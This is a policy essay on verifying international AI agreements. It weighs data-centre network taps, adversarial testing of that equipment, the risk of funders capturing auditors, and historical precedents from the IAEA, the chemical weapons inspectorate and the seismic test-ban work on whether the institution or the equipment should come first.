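The host would hide violations in the server's work, and the visitors would try to find them. If the visitors examined 300 hidden violations of one kind and caught them all, observers could be about 95% confident that the method misses fewer than 1% of that kind. A cleverer trick might still get past the visitors, so each team should invent its own trick and keep it secret until the end.

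A second contest would measure filterability. The visitors would keep everything the tap legitimately sent them and try to work out what the host had been doing, such as when the server was busiest or which job was the longest. The host would know the answers. If the visitors did no better than guessing, the host would have evidence that the tap reveals little beyond compliance on one server, though a larger site might leak in other ways.

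A security agency would decide whether the device could enter a real data centre, so engineers cannot give the final answer. Before and after the test, each government should ask its agency which of the three arrangements it would approve for a commercial site. If both agencies approved the visitors' tap after inspecting it, a single national builder could supply both sides. If they approved only the pair of taps, each country would need its own manufacturer, and a coalition or national institute could build one half without waiting for the other. If they approved only the joint design, that would be the strongest argument for a shared laboratory.

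Researchers could prepare the test before officials join. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends sharing testing methods through the official dialogue and, for less sensitive subjects, through unofficial meetings of experts. On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries might carry out research on verification that both could trust. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that practical arrangements will need more testing and that public authorities and companies will need to be involved.

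If security agencies refused to take part, or rejected all three arrangements even for a server with nothing secret on it, further improvements to the tap would probably not change their minds. Until their position changed, funders would do better to support satellite monitoring, chip records and other methods that need no equipment inside a rival's data centre.

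## Who pays, and whether the funder can bend the result

Even a small joint test of one network tap would need a funder, and officials in Beijing and Washington would want to know who it was. An AI company that paid for the test might steer the engineers away from the attacks most likely to succeed. The same worry applies to anyone who gives a builder money, machines, staff or a place to work.

### What the work costs

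Milton estimates that less than £15 million has been spent so far on verification research meant for international coordination, and thinks the total could be as low as £5–10 million. Canada and Germany have promised 300 million Canadian dollars, roughly ten times Milton's upper figure, to one nonprofit that is developing safer AI systems, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

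The next stage will cost more because engineers need modern AI hardware. IFP puts a single advanced server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system at over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster at perhaps tens of millions. One rack would use nearly a quarter of the £10 million project that Milton proposes for Britain. A complete verifiable data centre is harder to price. The facility in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is only a rough comparison, because RAND designed it to protect models from theft, not to show outsiders how anyone uses them.

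These sums are small for a leading AI company but large for a university, and one funder could easily dominate the field. A single £5 million donation would account for at least a quarter of all research funding to date.

### Four forms of capture

Capture can come from four directions, and each threatens a different kind of builder most.

| Who bends the work | Builder most exposed | Main channels |
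|---|---|---|
| The companies to be checked | National AI institutes | Access to models, staff, donated hardware |
| The host state | Chipmakers and cloud providers | Courts, export licences, requests from security agencies |
| A dominant donor | Universities, nonprofits and small firms | Grants, borrowed hardware, choice of what to measure |
| A member state that stalls | An international secretariat | Budgets, appointments, approval of methods |

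National institutes already depend on AI companies for access to their models, and some companies also give them money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AISI, according to Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026). The fund totals more than £27 million, and its other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It pays for research on making AI systems act as intended, not for AISI's tests of those companies' models, but the programme would shrink if the companies withdrew their funding.

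Staff may be a stronger channel of influence than money. Milton notes that AISI recruited technical staff from American AI developers for a "tour of duty" in government. They bring knowledge that the institute could hardly get elsewhere, but they also know what they could earn by going back. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that American professors of philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He worries that AI companies are hiring the outside experts best placed to criticise them.

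Chipmakers are more exposed to pressure from their home governments. Nvidia needs American licences to sell its most advanced chips in many countries, so it would find an informal request from Washington hard to refuse. A government that hosts a secretariat could also pressure the secretariat, for example by delaying visas. In a chip coalition, the United States would probably be both the largest donor and the home of the firms that design the chips, so the other members would struggle to overrule it.

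Small groups depend on a few donors, who can shape a field without interfering in any project. *Private capital in a public field* reports interviews with people who work in German global health policy. They described foundation grants as strategic and selective, and said that foundations spread them across advocacy groups, research institutes, think tanks, UN agencies and companies. Several thought this created policy networks that indirectly reflected the foundations' priorities. These impressions can't prove what the grants caused. Still, verification has so few projects that two or three donors could easily end up funding most of the people who review one another's work.

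A member state can weaken a secretariat by underfunding it, without tampering with any readings. If the budget allowed inspectors to make only 100 random checks instead of 300, the chance of catching a violation in 1% of the work would fall from 95% to 63%.

### What earmarked money did at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization gives each member state one vote, however much it pays. Members owe dues, but voluntary contributions now make up over 80% of the budget, according to *Enhancing the role of innovative financing in global health*. Donors earmark most of that money for particular purposes.

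The United States gave the World Health Organization about $218 million in dues and $1.065 billion in voluntary money in 2022–23, according to *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization*, so about 83% of its contribution was voluntary. The next largest donor in 2023 was the Gates Foundation, a private charity, ahead of China, according to *Controversies and conundrums in global surgery*.

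Earmarking has let donors influence the agenda of an organisation in which they can't outvote the others. *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* adds that low dues hold back programmes that members voted for. It also concludes that poorer countries seem to have even less influence in partnerships that include private funders than in the WHO. IFP's proposed verification consortium could have the same problem, since industry would help to lead it.

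An AI verification body could drift in the same way. Suppose its members vote to spend equally on location checks for chips and on network taps, but voluntary American contributions fund only the location checks. After five years, the body might be good at tracking American chips in Asia and poor at checking what American data centres are doing, even though nobody broke a rule.

### When the audited firm pays

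The WHO doesn't inspect its donors, so its history can't show whether payment changes what an inspector reports. More direct evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment kept this system for some plants and changed it for others. In the changed system, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the same plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

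Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. The plants they audited then cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change the findings, but the researchers made most of the changes together, so each one's contribution is unclear. The second measurement would be the hardest part to copy in AI. A technician can return to a chimney next week, but a second inspector could check a finished training run only if the data centre had kept the full records and someone had recorded their hashes at the time of the run.

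### Whether AI companies should pay

The practical reason for AI companies to pay is that they have the hardware and skills that everyone else lacks. They would also benefit. IFP points out that companies could adopt precautions that are too costly for one firm alone, such as leaving dangerous virology data out of training, if each could verify that the others had done the same. Their employees asked for these tools in July, and taxpayers might reasonably expect the industry to pay for them.

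Companies already pay outsiders to check AI's work in mathematics. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a private research charity, are committing $15 million in money and resources so that mathematicians can evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Company money does less harm in mathematics than it would in data-centre inspection, because other mathematicians can read the same proof and find a mistake, while few outsiders could find a violation that an inspector had missed inside a sealed data centre.

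The objection to a regulated firm funding its regulator is that the regulator will hesitate to upset a donor who can stop paying. *An IAEA for AI* (cknoll, 2026), an open letter asking Anthropic to provide the first billion dollars for an international verification agency, raises this objection itself. The letter, which cknoll says was drafted with Anthropic's Claude, cites the Gates Foundation's position at the WHO and admits that the problem would be worse here because the agency would oversee its own donor.

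A company's influence over the result depends heavily on whether it can withhold the money. Drugmakers pay the US Food and Drug Administration fees when they apply for approval, but the law sets those fees and a rejected applicant can't ask for a refund. The risk also depends on what the money is for. It is modest if a company funds a prototype whose design is public and which outsiders can attack, but much greater if the company funds the staff who decide whether it broke an agreement, even if the amount is small.

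### Six safeguards and how they fail

When a fixed formula sets each member's contribution, as at the test-ban Commission, no member can reward or punish a particular finding by changing its payment. But a member can still pay late or leave, as the United States has left the WHO. The formula can also fail when dues stay too low and the organisation turns to voluntary gifts to cover the gap. A verification body could refuse earmarked gifts, or cap them at a fixed share of its budget, but it would then have to do less whenever its members contributed too little.

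**Many donors.** A verification body with twenty equal donors can survive losing one, since it would lose only 5% of its budget. Having many donors protects it much less if they all want the same thing. Five AI companies might compete with each other and still all prefer a test that never looks at their most secret research. Donors could also pay through a separate foundation, as the WHO has arranged since 2020. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* explains that the foundation seeks money from companies and wealthy individuals whom the WHO can't approach directly, and that its founders promised to pass the money on as flexibly as possible. Such a foundation would protect a verification body only if donors couldn't attach conditions and outsiders could see who the donors were.

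**Escrow.** The open letter proposes that a neutral party hold Anthropic's billion dollars until a set number of other contributors had joined. Anthropic would then not be paying alone, and its gift would encourage others to give. But counting contributors isn't enough. If ten others gave $20 million each, Anthropic would still have supplied

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 200) = 83%

of the money. A better rule would release one dollar for each dollar that others paid, which would keep Anthropic's share at or below half. To bring its share down to a fifth, the others would have to give $4 billion. Escrow also gives the last necessary contributor a veto, and a company that disliked inspections could simply wait. A deadline and a smaller first payment would limit that delay. In any case, a billion dollars is about fifty times what the whole field has spent, and a new body could not use it well at once.

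**Payment as a condition of recognition.** Under the same letter's proposal, a company would have to pay to be recognised as a legitimate developer of advanced AI. This would spread the cost and stop companies from leaving it to others. But a body funded by these payments would lose money whenever it withdrew recognition from a large developer, which is when it would need to be independent. The letter also lists "a hand in writing the rules" as a benefit of paying, but this is one of the main ways a company could capture the body. Developers in China could ignore the scheme unless governments or customers refused to deal with unrecognised firms.

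Publishing test results lets outsiders find errors and makes it harder to bury a failure. It does little if the test was too narrow or if nobody outside can repeat the measurement. A builder should therefore publish its test plan before it starts, including the attacks it decided not to try and why. Funders would object that listing untried attacks helps cheats, and for some attacks they would be right. The builder could show those to a panel that includes the checking party instead of publishing them.

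**Limits on staff moves.** A rule could bar inspectors for, say, two years from joining a company they had checked. In a field with about 15 full-time engineers, it could also deter the few people able to do the work. The body could pay people while they waited, but if twenty engineers left in a year and each received $300,000, the cost would be $6 million, about half the US centre's budget. Disclosing past and promised jobs, and keeping people off checks of their former employers, would be cheaper, but neither would stop an inspector from being lenient with a company that might hire them later.

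### Current practice in the United States

Two American arrangements already call for outside auditors of AI companies. These audits cover the companies' own safety controls, not agreements between states, but they raise the same question of who should choose and pay the auditor.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it.

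In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States points out that the accord's signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, words that government lawyers would strike from a binding agreement. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the audited companies would help decide what a good audit looks like. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies one testing method.

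Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept a task too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs an audit firm that would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. Price competition could make the problem worse. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

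The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York do not require such audits.

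| | White House accord | Illinois law | Changed system in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company | Random assignment |
| Who pays | Presumably the company | The company | A central pool |
| Who checks the auditor | The company's board committee | Nobody routinely | Technicians who measure again |
| Penalty for the company | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Action by the state's pollution regulator |

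Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also mainly checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and it may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from both the published report and the state's copy. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

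The law is still stronger than the accord because it gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work and gives the public a redacted report within 30 days. A company can also comply by following a federal rule that Illinois has recognised as equivalent, but that rule must require independent audits. The accord requires nothing, so it would probably not qualify.

Illinois could close the gap by letting a state agency assign auditors and collect their fees from developers. In an agreement between countries, neither government could assign the auditors. The two sides could instead jointly approve a list of auditors and draw names from it with the coin-flip protocol that engineers propose for choosing random samples.

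### How to tell that a builder has been captured

Captured builders rarely leave a document that proves it, so outsiders have to look for patterns in the results. In Gujarat, the sign was a cluster of readings just below the limit. If an agreement capped the computing used in a training run, an inspectorate that kept finding runs at 98% or 99% of the cap would deserve a closer look. But developers might legally stop just short of the cap, so the next step would be for someone else to measure a few of the same runs.

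Repeat measurements can show bias as well as error. Suppose a second team disagrees with the original inspectors in 20 cases. If the inspectors were merely imprecise, about ten of their mistakes should favour the inspected party, and the chance that 16 or more would do so is about 0.6%. Finding 16 or more wouldn't show who had applied the pressure or how, but it would justify replacing the inspectors until someone found out.

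Other warning signs appear in the builder's decisions. It might drop a planned test soon after its main funder objects, publish good results within weeks and bad ones after a year, or replace an auditor who reported a problem. In a secretariat, one state's delegates might repeatedly ask for more study of the only method that would reveal activity in that state's data centres. Any of these decisions could have an innocent explanation, so builders should record their reasons at the time.

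These signs would not reveal a builder that honestly measured the wrong thing. To check for that, a team with no tie to the funder could plant violations it had designed itself at several sites, including the funder's. If inspectors caught 95 of 100 violations elsewhere but only 80 of 100 at the funder's sites, the funder's influence would be a likely explanation. If they missed one kind of violation everywhere, the team should ask who decided that inspectors didn't need to look for it.

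## Whether the institution or the equipment should come first

A funder who has worked out how to keep a builder honest still has to decide whether to pay first for an organisation that states will trust or for equipment that works. On the institution-first view, engineers can build the equipment quickly but governments take many years to accept an inspecting body, so work on the institution should begin now. On the equipment-first view, no government will accept inspections by a body whose tools nobody has tested, so prototypes should be built first.

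### The two arguments

The clearest institution-first argument is in the open letter of June 2026 that asked Anthropic for a billion dollars. In it, cknoll treats the verification method as an engineering problem and the neutral body as a problem of consent, which has historically taken about a decade to secure. The new body's founding statute would make commissioning the method its first duty, so that the body isn't an empty shell. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states created by a separate statute instead of making it an organ of the UN, so its existence doesn't depend on a Security Council veto.

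This is one person's proposal, and governments have not adopted the reasoning behind it. The Norwegian-Finnish call of September 2026 comes closest, but it doesn't claim that the institution has to come first.

cknoll believes that the founding duty would merge the two timelines, but a body that doesn't exist yet can't commission anything. If founding it took ten years and the tools took three more, the first inspection would happen in year 13. If other people started on the tools at once, they would be ready in year 3 and the new body would not have to commission them. The slowness of consent is a good reason to start negotiating early, but it gives engineers no reason to wait.

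IFP makes the main argument for building the equipment first. It takes the history of nuclear arms control as evidence that states often won't enter an agreement until they can verify it. IFP expects that if governments struck a deal before the technology was ready, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the certifying of compliance. That would favor countries with large spy services and leave other countries dependent on them.

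The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is often close to this view, but it makes the narrower claim that some small-scale checks on less sensitive work are already possible, while checks on the most sensitive work may need a few more years of development. It also wants research into how states that distrust each other could build a verification scheme together. Its summary doesn't imply that governments should delay founding a body until the equipment works. Similarly, IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures while the engineering continues.

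### How long two inspectorates took

Those who argue that the institution should come first cite the IAEA as an example. According to the agency's chronology, President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN in December 1953, and a conference of 82 states approved its statute in October 1956. The statute took effect in 1957, less than four years after Eisenhower's proposal.

In 1959, the safeguards division of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, had almost nothing to do. Grumm's *IAEA safeguards* describes a staff of five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors, no agreements and no facilities to inspect. The agency's board approved the first safeguards rules in 1961, and they covered only fairly small reactors. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway.

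Politics caused much of this delay. Fischer, who ran the agency's external relations from 1957, recalls in *Looking back* that the board met six or seven times in 1958, often for a week of bitter argument over who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge only in 1963. By then Euratom, the nuclear organisation of several Western European states, had long since drawn up its own system. Its members were allies, which made the politics easier, but their success suggests that the method was feasible in the 1950s.

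Demand for the agency's inspections was also low. The United States already inspected its own customers under bilateral agreements, and it transferred those rights to the agency only gradually in the 1960s. Grumm thinks countries first accepted safeguards mainly because they wanted a share of the new technology.

The equipment took much longer than the institution. Instruments on the general market proved inadequate, and improved devices for measuring the amount and composition of nuclear material were not ready for field tests until 1980, 18 years after the visit to Norway. The agency also spent several years in the 1970s turning phrases such as "timely detection" into numbers, compromising between what governments wanted and what instruments could do.

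The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) came about differently. According to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), talks began in 1968 and produced a final text in September 1992. States could sign the treaty from January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. The OPCW began its first inspection on 1 June, at an American plant that was destroying chemical weapons.

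The OPCW could start within five weeks because a preparatory commission had been working since 1993. OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports that future inspectors trained for five months at 24 locations in 14 countries, so the organisation had 111 inspectors on the day it opened.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Opening move | Speech, December 1953 | Talks begin, 1968 |
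| Founding text agreed | October 1956 | September 1992 |
| Text in force | 1957 | April 1997 |
| First inspection | 1962 | June 1997 |
| Opening move to first inspection | 8 to 9 years | About 29 years |
| Agreed text to first inspection | 5 to 6 years | Just under 5 years |

Of the 29 years it took to establish the OPCW, about 24 were spent agreeing on the treaty text. According to SIPRI, positions on the nature and extent of verification stayed far apart through the 1970s, and a second series of American-Soviet talks, starting in 1986, gave the process new momentum. The disagreement was political, but it was partly about how much an inspector would see, and tools that revealed less might have narrowed it. Any division of the delay into political and technical causes is therefore rough.

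Equipment caused smaller delays. Delegates' arguments over a list of approved inspection equipment helped delay the OPCW's first budget, according to the Acronym Institute. Five years after the OPCW's launch, members still had not agreed how to keep samples sent to outside laboratories secure and confidential, and manufacturers had stopped making some of the approved equipment.

These dates support cknoll's view on consent, since a decade looks optimistic compared with the chemical weapons talks. They give much less support to the idea that engineering is quick. They also count against the strongest equipment-first claim, because states founded the IAEA before it had any verification method. The biological weapons treaty counts against it too. Negotiators split off biological weapons in 1968 as the easier subject, and states signed the treaty in 1972 with no verification measures. SIPRI notes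 that allegations of violations have been difficult to follow up. States will sometimes sign an agreement without the tools to verify it, but then nobody may be able to check compliance.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

The closest precedent for building before a treaty put neither the institution nor the equipment first. In 1958, scientists meeting in Geneva proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 posts to detect nuclear tests, but nobody built it. After another meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional conferences would never produce a working system. They wanted a standing group of experts with a clear mandate from governments.

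The UN-linked disarmament committee in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. The group had no power to inspect anyone, and the test-ban treaty came twenty years later.

*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by the Italian expert, lists 27 countries that took part in the first four sessions, including the United States, Britain, India, Pakistan and both German states. Soviet experts missed the first session but joined soon afterwards. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986, ten years after other countries had started the technical group, and a later report to the Conference on Disarmament, the committee's successor, names China among the countries that had contributed national research. However, membership did not require China to admit inspectors.

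The group agreed every report, data format and procedure unanimously. It ran three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

In the first trial, in 1984, stations sent short measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was, over the telex network that weather services used. The second trial, which Console dates to 1991, lasted six weeks and added full recordings of the waves. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the results. Email worked much better than telex, and many countries managed the complicated procedures. But reconciling the four centres' results was so difficult that the experts concluded one centre would be better.

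The third trial tested that conclusion at full scale. *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, by North and Stead, describes how the Arlington centre became the single prototype, with American defence funding and visiting staff from more than 30 countries. North and Stead both worked there for a contractor. From January 1995 to February 2000, the centre collected data from over 200 facilities and published a reviewed list of seismic events for every day except during one week, when a database failed.

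Daily operation revealed problems that a design review would probably have missed. In October 1994, during the early tests, a very large earthquake near the Kuril Islands exposed a fault in the software that combined signals from different stations. Analysts rejected about half of the events the software proposed, and about a tenth of the events on the final list were ones they had added themselves. When two teams analysed the same data independently, they disagreed mainly about events close to the limit of detection.

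Politics also determined the timing here. Governments objected for years to sharing continuous recordings in real time, and dropped their objections only with the political changes around 1990. The group was then ready to use the data at once.

The handover to Vienna took years, even with a working prototype. In 1996 the experts asked the Conference on Disarmament to keep the trial going until the future CTBTO Preparatory Commission could take over the work and the cost. The Commission's first budget included computers, software, training and a communications line between Arlington and Vienna. Engineers delivered the software in a series of releases, the last due in early 2002. Vienna took responsibility for the daily results on 20 February 2000, and Arlington continued as a test site until the deliveries were complete.

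People moved as well as software. According to the Acronym Institute, Dahlman, who had chaired the group since 1983, became chair of the Commission's working group on verification. Other experts joined the Vienna staff or their countries' delegations.

An AI version of the seismic expert group would be harder. Earthquake recordings contain few secrets, so the United States could host the prototype without anyone fearing for their data, but a Chinese company could not send its server logs there. An AI expert group would probably have to begin with something as modest as jointly testing one network tap. It would also need time. The seismic experts had twenty years, but in 2017, when VERTIC was exploring a similar scientific group for nuclear disarmament, the UN's own panel on the subject had 15 days of meetings planned over two years.

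### Eight jobs for one system

The seismic group could design the system, the United States could host a prototype and the Vienna Commission could run the finished system because these were separate jobs. The same division works for Cankaya's proposed system, which taps a data centre's cables and recomputes a random sample of the centre's work. IFP, Milton and cknoll don't say who should do each job, so the assignment below is a judgement based on the five candidates' strengths and weaknesses.

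| Job | Best-placed builder | The next builder can take over when |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Universities and nonprofits | An outside team has built a working tap from the published design without help from its authors |
| Prototyping | Small engineering firms | Prototypes from two countries give the same hashes for the same traffic at the speed of a real cable |
| Hostile testing | Each side's national institute and security agency | Both sides know how often planted violations escape the checks |
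| Standards | A joint group of official experts | Both governments have accepted one record format, sampling rate and limit on false alarms |
| Manufacture | One maker in each rival country | Units that the other side has taken apart match the design |
| Installation | The data-centre operator, watched by both sides | Both sides agree that no untapped cable leaves the building |
| Operation | An international secretariat | Both governments receive the same evidence from every check |
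| Judging results | The governments | (last job) |

Universities and nonprofits can start research without permission, and a suspicious government can read what they publish. A consortium like the one IFP proposes would be a reasonable alternative for problems that appear only on large clusters, which few universities can afford.

Small firms are already building prototypes on borrowed or shared hardware. A national institute could build them instead and might get better machines from AI companies, but it would then be testing its own prototypes.

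Security agencies know how states attack equipment, but an agency that finds a flaw has a reason to keep it secret and use it later. Each side should therefore run its own tests, and a public contest with a prize should be open to everyone else. Some people would hold the contest first, because outsiders can believe its results, while no agency will publish its best methods. That order is defensible for the tap, because its design is public.

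Setting standards is the first job that needs governments. In the earlier example, 300 checks a day produced about eleven false alarms a year. To cut that to one, no more than about one check in 110,000 could raise a false alarm. The alternatives are fewer checks, which catch less cheating, or more disputes. Officials have to choose among these options, though engineers can calculate the trade-offs. The International Network of national institutes could draft standards sooner without China, but Beijing would then be asked to sign something it did not help write. Whoever writes the standards should plan regular revisions, because AI chips change faster than the chemical inspectors' instruments did.

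Using two manufacturers costs more than using one, but it lets each government rely on its own tap. One manufacturer would be enough if the joint test showed that both security agencies accept the same device. A like-minded coalition could produce one of the two taps. Only a chipmaker could supply anything that has to go inside the chip.

The operator's technicians already have access to the cables, so they should do the installation while both sides watch. At a military site, or one whose operator is under suspicion, the secretariat's own staff would be a better choice.

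Operating the equipment is the job that most needs an institution, because neither rival would let the other's agency stay in its data centres for years. If only two countries were involved, visiting teams could do most of this work, as they did under the 1987 missile treaty. Governments should judge serious violations themselves, as members of the test-ban system do, but they could let the institution's secretariat settle simple hardware faults under rules agreed in advance.

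Under this division of work, the first three jobs can proceed without a new institution. Standards need an official mandate but no headquarters, and only operation requires a staffed organisation. Governments still have to start preparing for that organisation early. If the equipment takes five years, as Harack and colleagues estimate, a founding text takes as long as the IAEA's did, and training inspectors takes five months, governments would have to begin drafting within about a year for the organisation to be ready when the equipment is. If the text takes as long as the chemical weapons talks did, they should already have started.

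### How a handover can fail

If the design is secret, the next builder can't check or repair the device it inherits. A firm that hopes to sell taps may hold back part of the design, or a security agency may classify its test results. A second team could rebuild the tap from the published design, which would reveal anything missing from it before a secretariat came to depend on the tap.

**One country's export controls** could block delivery of the equipment. The Arlington software reached Vienna even though an American defence agency had sponsored the centre. AI hardware faces stricter rules, and a neutral data centre in a third country would need advanced chips to recompute the inspected work. If Washington could revoke the licence for those chips, one party would have a veto over the inspectorate. The agreement could include a permanent exemption, or engineers could use unrestricted parts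 where possible.

A firm that patented the tap could charge each side to use it or refuse to license it, and a company from one of the rival countries might buy the firm. Funders can prevent this at little cost by making a free licence for treaty use a condition of the first grant. If they waited until the system depended on the patent, the owner could charge whatever it liked.

When staff don't move to the new centre, it loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which alarms usually turn out to be false. The seismic project reduced this loss by running both centres for two years and hiring people who had worked on the trials. A secretariat that relied on borrowed AI engineers would need to start training its own staff long before those engineers left.

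The successor may also never appear. The seismic experts waited two decades for a treaty, but a small firm can't wait that long once its grant runs out. While the experts waited, American and international earthquake services relied on the prototype's daily results and improved their own. Commercial customers and regulators could keep a network tap in use in the same way. Someone would still need money to adapt the design to each new generation of chips, and a national institute would most likely do this work.

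### What would settle the question

The quickest way to test the institution-first view is to ask Washington and Beijing to appoint a joint expert group through their AI dialogue, with a mandate of several years and no power to inspect. If they agreed, the group could start on standards while the engineering continued. If they refused a request so much smaller than an agency, drafting a statute for an inspectorate would have little point, and the money would be better spent on prototypes and on methods that need no consent.

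A pilot at one working data centre would test the claim that the engineering is quick. If, within two or three years, a tap and a recomputation system could catch nearly all the violations that skilled attackers planted there, cknoll would be right that institutions are the slower part. If the system still missed many of them after five years, an agency founded today would have had little to do in that time, much like the IAEA's safeguards division in 1959.

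The equipment-first view also assumes that working tools change what governments are willing to sign, and experts at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether they do. Researchers could test this by asking officials in several countries which limits on AI they would support, showing them the pilot's results, and asking again a few months later. If hardly any officials changed their answers, unproven equipment would not be the obstacle to an agreement.
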